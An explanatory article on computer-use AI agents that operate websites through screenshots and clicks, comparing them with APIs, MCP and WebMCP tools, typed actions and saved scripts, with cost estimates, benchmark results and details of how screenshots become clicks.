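# Computer-use agents: how AI operates websites through the screen where no API exists

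## What a computer-use agent is

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer the way a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent looks at screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolls and typed text until it finishes or gets stuck. Because it uses the same interface as a person, it can in principle work on any website that a person can use, including the many that have no API.

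Two office jobs show the appeal of computer-use agents. Suppose a small exporter wants prices from a dozen carriers to send one pallet from Leeds to Lyon. Each carrier has its own quote form on its website, so a clerk types the same addresses, weight and dimensions twelve times and copies twelve prices into a spreadsheet. Or suppose a building firm wants to bid for public work. Ministries, regions, cities and hospitals may each publish invitations to bid, or tenders, on their own web portals, so someone at the firm checks a long list of bookmarked portals every morning for new listings.

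Mistakes have different consequences in the two jobs. Checking portals is a read task, in which the agent only finds information, and an error means a missed or misreported tender. Asking for a quote is often a write task, in which the agent submits something. On some carriers' sites the form only triggers a calculation, but on others it goes to a salesperson, who receives any wrong weight or duplicate request.

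Vendors already propose both kinds of work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page about a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, lists requesting quotes from businesses as a sample task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) suggests having ChatGPT check websites and dashboards each morning and report what changed. Neither example concerns freight or tenders specifically, but the actions would be much the same.

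### What it means for a site to have no API

An API (application programming interface) is a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another without using the screen. A carrier with a quoting API publishes the address where programs send requests, the fields each request must contain, and the format of the reply. The exporter's software sends one message with the origin, destination, weight and dimensions, and gets back a price, a currency and a delivery time, each under a fixed label. The carrier can redesign its website without breaking this exchange, as long as it keeps the API as documented.

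A carrier without an API may keep the same price in the same kind of database, but it shows that price only on a web page designed for people, after someone submits a form. A program that needs the price has to submit the form too, then find the price among the menus, logos and cookie notices. A small exporter faces the same problem if the carrier has an API but opens it only to large customers.

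Some desktop software also lacks an API. When GitHub (2026) added computer use to Copilot, its AI assistant, in October, it listed older programs that have only a graphical interface among the things Copilot could now use. Some websites now offer agents ready-made tools through WebMCP, a proposed web standard that OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes, so agents don't have to rely on clicks alone. As with an API, the site's owner has to do some work to provide these tools.

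### The loop, and the systems that resemble it

A computer-use agent works in a loop. A harness, the code between the model and the computer, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's instruction. The model interprets the screenshot, chooses a next step and issues an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the launch announcement for one such model, calls the three stages perception, reasoning and action. That model hands over to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use* (2024) reports that early corporate users of its version were attempting tasks of dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

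A screenshot shows only part of what the computer holds. If a portal lists its newest tender on the second page of results and the agent never opens that page, the agent's input looks the same as it would if there were no new tenders.

A chatbot with web search only sends a query to a search engine, reads the text that comes back and writes an answer. It can find a carrier's quote page, but it cannot tell the exporter what the pallet will cost, because that price does not exist until someone submits the form. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues define agents as systems that carry out actions themselves. They exclude chatbots that only give advice for a person to follow. They include systems that write code if an interpreter then runs that code against the interface, so an agent by their definition need not move a mouse pointer.

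Browser agents are more like computer-use agents, but they work only inside a web browser and may read a page's code as well as, or instead of, its pixels. They can read that code as the DOM, which is the browser's internal tree of buttons, fields and text, or as the accessibility tree, a simplified list of the same elements made for screen readers. A computer-use agent in the full sense works from the screen image and can use any program on the desktop, such as the PDF viewer showing a downloaded tender document.

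Anthropic sells both kinds, and its documentation separates them more clearly than most. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, its AI model Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, Claude uses a browser. It operates the screen only when neither works, and Anthropic describes this as slower and more error-prone than using a connector. The two kinds are less distinct in other products. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a virtual computer with a text browser, a visual browser and a command line, and the model chose among them. Sager and colleagues also found no unified terminology in the field. Anyone comparing two agents' results therefore needs to check what each could read before attributing a difference to the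 model.

### From fixed scripts to language models

Programs that read screens are much older than language models. Screen scraping means picking data out of a display made for people. This was fairly easy on an old mainframe terminal because a given figure always appeared at the same row and column. On a web page, the scraper searches the code for a known marker, such as an element named "total-price". Robotic process automation also takes actions, using a software robot that replays a script to open a page, copy a cell, paste it into another program and press a button.

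Such scripts are quick and cheap to run, and they do the same thing every time, but they can break when a website changes. A script that finds the weight field by its position or internal name will either stop or type the weight into the wrong box if the carrier adds a field above it or renames it. Someone then has to repair the script. The exporter needs a script for each of its twelve carriers, and the building firm needs one for each portal on its list. A broken script on a tender portal can also return an empty list, which looks the same as a day with no new tenders.

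Researchers meanwhile tried to get programs to learn the work. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built *World of Bits*, a platform on which agents did web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. They paid crowdworkers to write questions and to demonstrate, on real websites, how to answer them. Because the web changes, they recorded the traffic between browser and site and replayed it offline, so that every agent faced the same pages. The agents learned partly by imitating the demonstrations and partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, and they managed a range of the tasks. Trial and error is slow on web forms, however, because almost every random sequence of clicks and keystrokes achieves nothing and so gets no reward.

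Because language models are trained on large amounts of text, including web code, they can already match a box labelled "Collection postcode" to the address in the user's instruction, even on an unfamiliar site. Sager and colleagues, who reviewed 87 agents from 2018 to 2024, place the shift from reinforcement learning to general-purpose models at the release of ChatGPT. Agents first worked from text, and 35 of the 87 used only a textual version of the screen. By 2024 images had become the most common input, helped by models that could handle both pictures and words.

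### The products

Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024, the first company to do so with a leading model. It called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised starting with low-risk tasks, because the model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. On OSWorld, a set of test tasks on full desktop operating systems, Anthropic reported 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% when the model was allowed more steps. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released its Computer-Using Agent in a product named Operator, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI reported 38.1% on the same test, against 72.4% for people. Both companies have since moved to far stronger models.

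The products have changed almost as fast. Google ended Project Mariner, its experimental browser agent, on 4 May 2026, about seventeen months after introducing it. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 and had decided to drop it by the following July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, and a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Atlas is scheduled to stop working on August 9, 2026*, both gave a target date of 9 August. OpenAI has since confirmed in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* that it retired the browser, but it doesn't give the exact day.

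Atlas's functions moved into the ChatGPT app. Since July 2026, OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. It can use the web through a browser in the desktop app, a browser in the cloud, or a Chrome extension that puts ChatGPT in the user's own browser. A separate Computer Use feature clicks and types across the user's desktop programs. According to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser was limited to public pages, and a task stopped at any login or payment. By November, users could sign in through a secure form and let the agent continue in their account, so it can use portals that require registration.

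In 2026, Anthropic brought computer use to ordinary subscribers through Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, and Claude Code, its programming tool. The feature began as a research preview on macOS, according to Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*, and is now in beta on Windows as well. Anthropic still warns that complicated tasks sometimes need a second try and advises against using the feature for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. GitHub's version, a public preview for macOS and Windows, asks for approval before it controls an app.

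### Websites that all differ

A company that needs one website every day can pay somebody to write a script for it. Computer-use agents have the most to offer in the harder case, where a company needs a long list of websites that do the same job in different ways.

The exporter has to fill in a different form on each carrier's site. One carrier may ask for the total weight and another for the weight of each piece, in kilograms or pounds. One site accepts a typed address, while another requires the user to pick a suggestion from a drop-down list. A third shows the price only after the user enters a telephone number. The portals the building firm uses may be in several languages and write the third of April as 03/04 or 04/03. Some show everything openly, and others require users to register before they can see the documents.

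The code beneath the pages also varies in ways visitors don't notice. A field may have a helpful internal name or none, and what looks like a table may be coded as one or as a set of separate boxes. Sager and colleagues hypothesize that this variation makes agents trained on page code brittle, and that screenshots are the better input because design conventions make pages look more alike than their code does. They cite results on Mind2Web, a test built from realistic websites, where text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time and the best image-based agent reached 38%. However, the two groups ran on different models, so the gap can't be attributed to screenshots alone.

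The cloud browser doesn't have the saved passwords or open sessions on the user's machine, so the user must sign in to each site separately and enter any security code. Claude's built-in browser also starts without the user's logins, but Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains how to import them site by site. Some websites also block automated visitors. OpenAI warns that a site may block ChatGPT even when the same page opens normally in the user's browser.

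An agent's success can depend heavily on the site, as an early and very small trial illustrates. OpenAI ran its 2025 agent ten times on each of a handful of tasks. It succeeded every time at building a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app, but only three times at finding a suitable house on the property site Redfin. On Tagvenue, which lists halls for hire, it succeeded three times with a plain request and eight times when the request gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters. On an unfamiliar HTML editor it succeeded four times, which OpenAI attributed partly to the agent's limited training on such interfaces. OpenAI picked these tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, and the model is long out of date, so the individual figures predict little about a current product.

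An average score doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across sites. If an agent gets each of the twelve carriers right 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will return a complete and correct set of prices in only about 28% of runs (0.9¹²). An agent that always succeeds on eleven carriers and always fails on the twelfth has a slightly higher average, 92%, but never completes the set. The exporter would probably still prefer the second agent, because a clerk who knows which carrier fails can fetch that one price by hand.

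## When clicking is needed and when an API is better

The exporter's clerk can look up the twelfth price by hand, but there may be a way to get it without anyone clicking, depending on why the carrier appears to have no API. People use "no API" to describe four different situations, which need different remedies.

### Four meanings of "no API"

Some sites have no public API. A regional haulier may offer only a quote form, or a town council only a page of tenders. The page probably exchanges data with a server in the background, but the owner hasn't documented that exchange and can change it at any time. A company that wants the data regularly has to have a person, a script or an agent go through the pages.

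Other owners have an API but reserve it for partners, such as customers who sign a contract or ship a certain volume. The exporter can ask for access or ship through a broker that already has it. Even a public API may require a key or registration of the application, or strictly limit use, as Jiang, Xi and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026).

An API can also be open to everyone but lack the function a user needs. Jiang and colleagues write that public APIs often cover searching and looking things up, while the steps that finish a task are available only on web pages. A travel site may provide flights and prices through its API but handle seat selection, baggage and refunds only on its website. A carrier's API could similarly offer parcel tracking but not shipping prices.

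Finally, even if every site on the list has a suitable API, connecting them all may cost too much. For each site, a developer has to read the documentation, obtain credentials, match the site's fields to the company's own and test the result. A building firm that monitors sixty portals has to do this sixty times and then keep all the connections working.

Zecchini, who runs research at the web consultancy Merj, states in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that most sites have no public API and that existing APIs often omit key features, but gives no count for either claim. Both example trades have some APIs, however. UPS and FedEx offer rate APIs to customers with an account. The European Union publishes notices of large public contracts on its tender site, TED, which has an API for searching them. A building firm could find large contracts through that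 API and use an agent only for portals that list smaller ones.

### Arguments for and against the screen

The main attraction of the screen is that it already exists, so the owner doesn't have to build anything more for an agent. The user needs no key or documentation, and one agent can visit sixty portals without sixty connections. It can also work inside the user's own login, where the account's discounts and half-finished forms are. (Some owners forbid or block agents all the same.)

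Clicking is slower and more expensive than using an API because the model has to interpret a new screenshot at every step. Jiang and colleagues estimate that booking a trip or checking out can take tens of steps, and that work across several sites can easily take more than a hundred. An API may need only one request. Longer sequences are also more likely to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish a 40-step task only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰). Real agents recover from some mistakes, so that figure is pessimistic.

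Reflex's *Computer use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs* measures the cost difference, but it tested only one browser agent working from screenshots. Reflex also has an interest in the result, since it sells software that generates APIs for the applications its customers build. Its reasoning is more useful than the 45x figure. Reflex argues that better models will make each step cheaper but won't reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines that. This is true of models that issue one click at a time, but less true of newer systems that write a short program to carry out several clicks at once. Reflex recommends screen agents for applications that the user doesn't control, which include every carrier and portal in the two examples.

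### The same tasks by API and by browser

The most detailed comparison is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which tested three types of agent on 729 tasks. The agents worked on test copies of three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development, and ERPNext for accounts and stock. Typical tasks were to create a record, filter a list or order a laptop from a catalogue. After each task that changed something, a program checked the platform's records for the right change.

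One agent worked through a browser, using the accessibility tree and screenshots. Another wrote commands in a terminal and called the platform's API directly. The third picked from a fixed list of tools, such as "create incident", through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The researchers repeated the comparison with four models. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average model cost and time per task.

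| Model | Browser agent | Terminal agent using the API | Agent with ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29, 123 s | 72.7%, $0.56, 53 s | 32.9%, $0.51, 26 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97, 114 s | 78.7%, $1.22, 77 s | 39.2%, $0.58, 28 s |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43, 117 s | 73.5%, $0.19, 96 s | 38.8%, $0.23, 57 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69, 106 s | 77.5%, $0.09, 54 s | 37.1%, $0.11, 29 s |

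With three of the four models, the browser agent and the terminal agent completed almost the same share of tasks. The browser agent cost between two and eight times as much and took up to about twice as long. An even simpler agent, which could only send requests to the API, completed 73.5% of tasks with Sonnet 4.6 at $0.15 each, less than a twentieth of the browser agent's cost.

The agent with ready-made tools did badly because its tools lacked many functions. On ServiceNow, 210 of the 330 tasks needed something no tool offered, such as ordering from the catalogue. A tool for creating a record might accept a handful of fields when the API beneath it accepted dozens. Even on the tasks the tools did cover across the three platforms, this agent reached only 51.6% with Sonnet 4.6, against about 70% for the browser agent, so an incomplete API can work less well than clicking through a slow screen.

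The browser agent also clearly outperformed the terminal agent on a few kinds of task. For example, ServiceNow lets an administrator temporarily act as another user. The terminal agent failed this task every time. It found what looked like the right API address and received a success response, but nothing changed because the feature depends on session data kept in the browser. The browser agent succeeded 95% of the time by opening a menu and picking the user.

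Bechard and colleagues work for ServiceNow, and all three platforms have extensive APIs. The models probably also learned a lot about ServiceNow and GitLab in training. A small carrier's API would be less familiar to them and perhaps less complete. The study is good evidence of what a company saves when a full API exists, but not of how browser agents perform on sites without one.

Giving one agent both a terminal and a browser helped little or not at all. With Opus 4.6, the combined agent completed 81.4% of tasks, slightly more than with either tool alone, at $2.22 per task. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed 72.0%, no better than the cheaper terminal-only agent. On ServiceNow, the Sonnet version made 82% of its calls through the browser, although it had instructions to prefer the terminal for work with data.

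Results are similar for desktop programs. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a prepared set of commands for each program. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of tasks, taking 456 seconds on average, and the best command-line agent completed 48.2%, taking 188 seconds. The commands were again the problem, since they could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decided whether a task had succeeded. When the researchers added the missing commands, the command-line agent's success rate rose to 69.3%. They treat that figure as an upper bound because they used the checks themselves to find out which commands were missing.

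An older test, *MCPWorld* (2025), found the same order, with success rates of 75.12% for an agent using both the screen and MCP tools, 70.65% for one using only the screen and 53.23% for one using only MCP tools. But the screen-only agent's success rate fell much more steeply as tasks became more complex. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also found that adding tools to screen agents improved accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models.

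More recent results suggest that accuracy is becoming a weaker reason to avoid the screen. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built software for four kinds of task, such as navigating a 3D building, and let the same model use it through either the screen or an API. Scores differed by at most four points, and the model scored higher with the screen on two of the four. The researchers designed these screens for agents, so a carrier's form with pop-ups and drop-down lists may well be harder. They expect that the two routes may still differ in efficiency.

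For read tasks, an agent can first try searching for and reading web pages, which usually takes fewer resources than operating the site. *HyWe* (2026) compared the two approaches. Where both succeeded, operating the site typically used 1.9 to 9 times as many resources, depending on the measure. The search agent solved 16 tasks that the site-operating agent did not. In 12 of them, it skipped the site's menus by going straight to a deep link or to a web address containing the search terms. A tender portal whose results page has the second kind of address offers something close to an undocumented API. The site-operating agent solved 18 tasks that the search agent did not, most often because the information appeared only after some interaction. Shipping quotes are an example of such information.

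### When a connection pays for itself

Where an API exists and is open, the choice comes down to how often the company will use it. Suppose that connecting one site costs $2,000 of a developer's time, that one run of an agent costs $1, and that a request through the finished connection costs almost nothing. The connection then pays for itself after 2,000 runs on that site. In general, the break-even number of runs is

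N = C ÷ (a − b),

where C is the cost of connecting the site, a is the cost of one agent run and b is the cost of one request through the API.

The $2,000 is only a round assumption, but the $1 is within the range of $0.43 to $3.97 per task that Bechard and colleagues measured for browser agents. The break-even point is about 4,650 runs at $0.43 per task and about 500 runs at $3.97.

If the exporter asks each of its twelve carriers for one price every working day, it makes about 250 runs a year on each site and needs eight years to reach 2,000 runs. Connecting all twelve would cost $24,000, while the agent costs about $3,000 a year. A freight forwarder that asks one carrier for 100 prices a day reaches 2,000 runs in 20 working days and should build the connection. The choice depends on the number of runs on each site, not the total. The building firm makes 15,000 runs a year across its sixty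 portals, but that is only 250 on each.

The calculation so far ignores maintenance and errors. API connections need some upkeep because keys expire and site owners release new versions. If upkeep costs $300 a year per carrier, the exporter never breaks even on the API connections, since the agent costs only $250 a year per carrier.

Errors, by contrast, lower the break-even point. If three-quarters of agent runs succeed, and the clerk notices and repeats every failure, each correct price costs $1.33 to obtain and the break-even point falls to 1,500 runs. Checking each run for two minutes, at $30 an hour, adds another dollar to the original $1 and would by itself halve the break-even point to 1,000. A wrong price that nobody notices could cost more than the repeated runs or the checking.

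The cost of connecting a site may also fall as coding agents do more of the work. At $200 per site, the exporter would break even in less than a year, not counting upkeep. But if a carrier has no API or won't open it, the exporter has nothing to connect to, whatever the cost.

### Tools in place of clicks

Several proposals aim to make clicking unnecessary by giving agents something better to use. They differ mainly in who has to do the work.

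Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024. As *MCP-Eco* (2026) explains, a server offers tools, and an agent connected to it can list them, read what each one does and call one. Every server uses the same format, so developers don't have to write new code to link each agent to each service. The protocol is much less help with a site that has no API, because a tool needs some way to reach the data, and that is usually an API.

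MCP has spread quickly, although many of the tools don't work. *Ads for Agents* (2026), a November study of advertising inside MCP servers, found 98,542 servers open to anyone, with 1,179,788 tools. Of the 463,551 tools judged suitable for testing, 46% returned a usable result. That share is lower partly because the test stopped calling servers that kept failing. Among the tools that were called, 60% returned something usable. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) had earlier counted 177,000 tools up to February, but it used software repositories and downloads, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.

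WebMCP, the proposed standard that OpenAI's desktop app supports, puts the tools inside the web page. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, the page's code registers each function with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. An agent in the browser asks for the list of functions and calls the one it wants, and the browser runs it in the page with the user's login. A carrier could register a function called "get quote" that takes two postcodes and a weight. The agent would then make one call instead of finding the right boxes and choosing from a drop-down list of addresses.

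Google (2026) argues for WebMCP using the example of a traveller planning a trip to several cities, whose agent would request the itinerary directly instead of clicking through travel forms. Early adopters report that agents with such tools still need accurate information about policies, eligibility and exceptions (InfoQ, 2026). For example, a quote tool that omits the surcharge for remote postcodes would return the wrong price.

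Large companies support WebMCP, but it is still at an early stage. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were adding it to live products. In September, *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) described it as a draft from a community group at the W3C, the body that sets web standards, that was not on the path to becoming an official standard. Its designers had already removed or moved several of its functions that year. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), a notice from the developers of the software Chrome is built on, schedules a public trial for versions 149 to 156 and a release in version 157. In October, Google (2026) still described WebMCP as subject to change. No figures are available for how many carriers or tender portals have added WebMCP tools, and the exporter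 shouldn't plan on their sites having them.

### Typed actions and the site owner

Jiang and colleagues make the most general argument for replacing clicks, and their approach doesn't require waiting for each site to offer an API. They propose typed actions, which they call web verbs. Each verb completes a whole task on a website in one call, taking named inputs of set types and returning a result with fixed labels. Their verb for Google Maps takes a start and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. To do this, a prepared script opens the page, fills in both boxes, selects driving and reads the answer. If a site has an API, the verb can use that instead, and the agent makes the same call either way.

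The researchers argue that this makes an agent's work easier to check as well as faster. In one example, a user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance to a set of museums. With the verb, the agent wrote a short program that looked up the distance between every hotel and museum and added up the distances for each hotel. A browser agent instead put the museums on a single route and used its length. Every click worked and the result looked plausible, but the route's length was not the total the user had asked for. An exporter comparing prices with and without fuel surcharges could run into the same kind of error.

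Jiang and colleagues report that their verbs completed all of the more than one hundred complex tasks they tried, on more than ten websites. However, they wrote the verbs and assembled the tasks themselves, and they describe a browser agent's attempts at only two tasks. The result shows that typed actions can work well on sites that somebody has prepared, but it is little evidence of how they compare with browser agents in general.

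Jiang and colleagues also answer several objections. To the objection that better models will make the extra layer unnecessary, they reply that errors accumulate over long sequences of clicks, and that training alone won't easily remove them. The near-ties that Aggarwal and Welleck found weaken this reply on accuracy, but the difference in cost remains. Jiang and colleagues accept another objection, that nobody can write actions for the whole web, but reply that most requests break down into a smaller number of common operations.

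Getting site owners to offer typed actions is a harder problem, because the reasons that keep them from publishing APIs still apply. Owners may not have the time, and some earn money from people looking at their pages. Jiang and colleagues argue that a verb is easier to add than an API because it can reuse the steps a page already offers, and that outsiders can write verbs without waiting for the owner, much as people write browser extensions. A verb can also pause for the user to confirm a step, which leaves room for consent and advertising.

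This reply is only partly convincing. A verb that an outsider builds on the page is still a script, with the usual weaknesses, and an owner that blocks agents can block it too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that sites add permanent labels to the parts of a page that verbs rely on, but that also requires the owner to act. So the owner has to adopt typed actions or at least permit them. A carrier that reserves its API for partners presumably does so on purpose, and it has no obvious reason to offer the same prices to every agent through WebMCP.

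### Scripts that agents write for themselves

A middle option requires nothing new from the site's owner. Once an agent has worked out how to use a carrier's form, it can save what it learned for later runs to reuse. Jiang and colleagues suggest a tool that records an agent's actions in the browser and turns them into a function. OpenAI's models can already work partly in this way. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write code to operate the interface, because one piece of code can combine several actions, repeat them or make them depend on a condition.

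Bechard and colleagues measured the savings from reuse, though for agents that call APIs, by letting the terminal agent keep notes and scripts from one task to the next. Its average cost per task fell by 43.7% on ServiceNow, from $0.78 to $0.44, and by 23.9% on ERPNext. On GitLab, which was already familiar to the model, the cost rose slightly. Most of what the agent recorded concerned pitfalls, such as which internal field matches a label on the screen. A script for a carrier's form would need the same sort of detail.

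Ianta and Stroulia (2026), in *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents*, did something similar for an agent that works through web pages. Their system, OdoBot, combines recorded demonstrations of tasks on a site into a map of the clicks, page changes and server requests that each task involves. For a new task, it follows the map and sends the model only the relevant part of each page. It checks its progress by comparing the live server requests with the recorded ones, without calling the model. On 45 tasks in Canvas, a system that universities use to run courses, OdoBot used 44% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than one rival agent and 80% fewer than another. Both rivals date from 2024, and the test covered a single application, so the savings across sixty portals could be quite different.

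Reusing a script greatly increases the number of runs needed to justify an API connection. Suppose an agent spends $20 working out a site and writing a script, and each later run costs five cents. A $2,000 API connection would then need 39,600 runs to pay for itself. Script repairs would lower that number, because a saved script can fail in the same ways as a hand-written one, sometimes by returning an empty list from a tender portal. A careful set-up would treat an unexpected empty list as a fault and send the agent back to read the page and rewrite the script.

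## How an agent turns a screenshot into a click

An agent has to work through a carrier's form every time it fills it in, unless it saves a script the first time. Working through the form takes many small steps, most of which end in clicking or typing at the right place on the screen.

### One step on a quote form

Suppose the exporter's agent has opened a carrier's form on a 1920 × 1080 screen, which has about 2.07 million pixels. The addresses are filled in, but the weight box is still empty. The harness takes a screenshot and usually shrinks it, because models accept images only up to a certain size. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives a limit of 1568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million in total, and recommends starting with 1280 × 720. Some models accept larger images, up to 3.75 million pixels for Claude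 Opus 4.7 and up to 10.24 million according to OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier guide for developers. The OpenAI guide recommends full resolution for more accurate clicks.

The harness encodes the smaller image as text and sends it to the model with the exporter's instruction, a list of the actions the model may use and a record of earlier steps. Anthropic advises putting the instruction before the image, because the model clicks more accurately when the description of what to look for comes first.

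The model may then write some reasoning, for example that the form still needs a weight, and return an action. In Anthropic's current documentation, *Computer use tool*, a click is a short message containing the name "left_click" and a pair of numbers. The pair [620, 410] means 620 pixels from the left edge of the image and 410 from the top.

These numbers refer to the shrunken image, so the harness has to convert them to positions on the real screen:

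x on screen = x in image × (screen width ÷ image width)

y on screen = y in image × (screen height ÷ image height)

Here both ratios are 1.5, and the harness clicks at (930, 615). Some models return coordinates on a fixed scale instead of in pixels. Google's models do this, and the developer's code converts the coordinates to positions in the browser window. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a family of small models from Apple, uses a 999 by 999 grid, so the middle of the image is always at about (500, 500). With either method, the harness has to know the real size of the area it is clicking in.

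After the click, the harness waits briefly for the page to respond and takes a new screenshot. If the cursor is now in the weight box, the model's next action is to type the weight. The loop ends when the model replies without another action or the harness reaches its step limit. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to examine a screenshot after every step.

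Newer models can also send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. This saves time, but if the click misses, the typing goes into the wrong box or nowhere. Anthropic therefore tells developers to run the actions in order and stop at the first failure. The harness can still miss some failures, because a click on blank space usually raises no error. A batch can also fill in and submit a form in a single turn, so if a carrier's form goes to a salesperson, the harness should ask the user for approval before the click that submits it, not just once per turn.

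### Actions and memory

An agent chooses from a small set of actions. OpenAI lists nine: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot. Anthropic's tool has seventeen, including right-click, middle-click, triple-click and holding a key down. Its zoom action returns one part of the screen in full detail, which an agent could use to read a fuel surcharge in small print under a price. Browser harnesses often add actions that open an address, go back a page or switch tabs.

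At each step, the model can use only the text and images it receives with the request, which make up its context. Anthropic puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so about 110 to 200 screenshots would fill a context of 200,000 tokens. Developers therefore delete old images. For the 4.6 and 4.7 models, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots and removing older ones 25 at a time. Deleting an image at every step would lose the large discount that providers give on the part of a request that is identical to the previous one.

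Deleting screenshots can affect the result as well as the cost. Suppose the agent reads the third carrier's price on the screen, doesn't write it down and goes on to the fourth. Once the harness deletes that screenshot, the agent no longer has the price. For tasks longer than about 50 actions, Anthropic recommends that a model also write a summary of the work so far. The summary should repeat the user's instructions word for word and list what is finished, what remains and which approaches failed.

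The browser stores things such as the login and a half-completed form separately from the model's conversation. OpenAI warns that continuing the conversation does not restore the browser session. If the browser crashes after the exporter has signed in, the model's record may still include a successful login that is no longer active.

### What an agent can see of a page

A screenshot is only one way to present a page to a model. The table shows how the same weight box might appear in four common forms, and what an agent could miss in each.

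| Input | How the weight box appears | What the agent can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A picture of the box and its label | Anything off the screen, text that appears only when the pointer hovers, and some menus |
| DOM | The box's code, with its internal name | Whether something covers the box, and text inside pictures |
| Accessibility tree | A line such as "textbox, Total weight (kg)" | Elements the site's developers left unlabelled, and much of the layout |
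| Numbered marks | A screenshot with "15" drawn on the box, often with a list in which item 15 is the box | Elements the marking program overlooked, and details under the marks |

Screenshots are available everywhere. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on desktops, phones and websites, uses them by default because some applications don't provide clean data about their buttons and fields. Screenshots are harder to use for small targets. In an example from Anthropic, a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display shrinks to about five pixels when the image is scaled down to 1280 × 720.

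*A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes image-based agents as often struggling to locate elements precisely, citing work from 2024 and 2025. The best models have since improved considerably. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 tasks in which a model must point to the right place on a screenshot. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.9%, Claude Opus 5 85.3% and GPT-5.5 74.5%.

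Page code gives exact labels and positions, but it can be too long for a model to take in. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, found one program that could pass more than 530,000 tokens of page content to a model with a limit of 128,000. The accessibility tree is much shorter. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one Wikipedia page in both forms. A link that needs a full HTML tag with several attributes in the page code needs only a short line in the tree, giving its role and name.

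However, the tree's usefulness depends on how well the site is labelled. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial sites don't fully meet accessibility guidelines because their developers didn't do the extra work. When a link or image has no name in the tree, *Region4Web* (2026) uses its address from the page code instead. But a calculator icon on a carrier's site may have neither a name nor a helpful address, even though a person would recognise it immediately.

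Numbering the elements in a screenshot lets the model answer "click 15" instead of giving coordinates. *SCUBA* (2025), a test on Salesforce's business software, shows a marked screenshot next to a list in which item 15 is a search box. The method avoids coordinate errors, but *Weblica* (2026) objects that it depends on detecting the elements accurately and clutters the image.

Of the 40 open-source agents that Shao and colleagues studied, 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only page structure and 27% used both. Extra information seems to help stronger models more. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared the accessibility tree with fuller HTML on tasks in office software, and more capable models made better use of the HTML. An agent that finds the building firm's tenders could reasonably read exact reference numbers from the page's code and check the screenshot to see which filter is active.

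### How models learn to use a screen

Grounding, the most basic skill, is turning an intention such as "press Get quote" into the right place on the screen. Each training example pairs a screenshot and an instruction with the correct position. Gao and colleagues start MintAct's training with such examples, using high-resolution images from public datasets. These examples teach the model to find a button but not to decide when to press it.

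An agent needs examples of whole tasks to learn from. In 2017, crowdworkers demonstrated web tasks for World of Bits. Several recent projects instead get most of their examples from stronger models. Gao and colleagues had a larger model attempt tasks from a very wide range of sites, used another model to judge the results, and kept about 51,700 successful runs for training.

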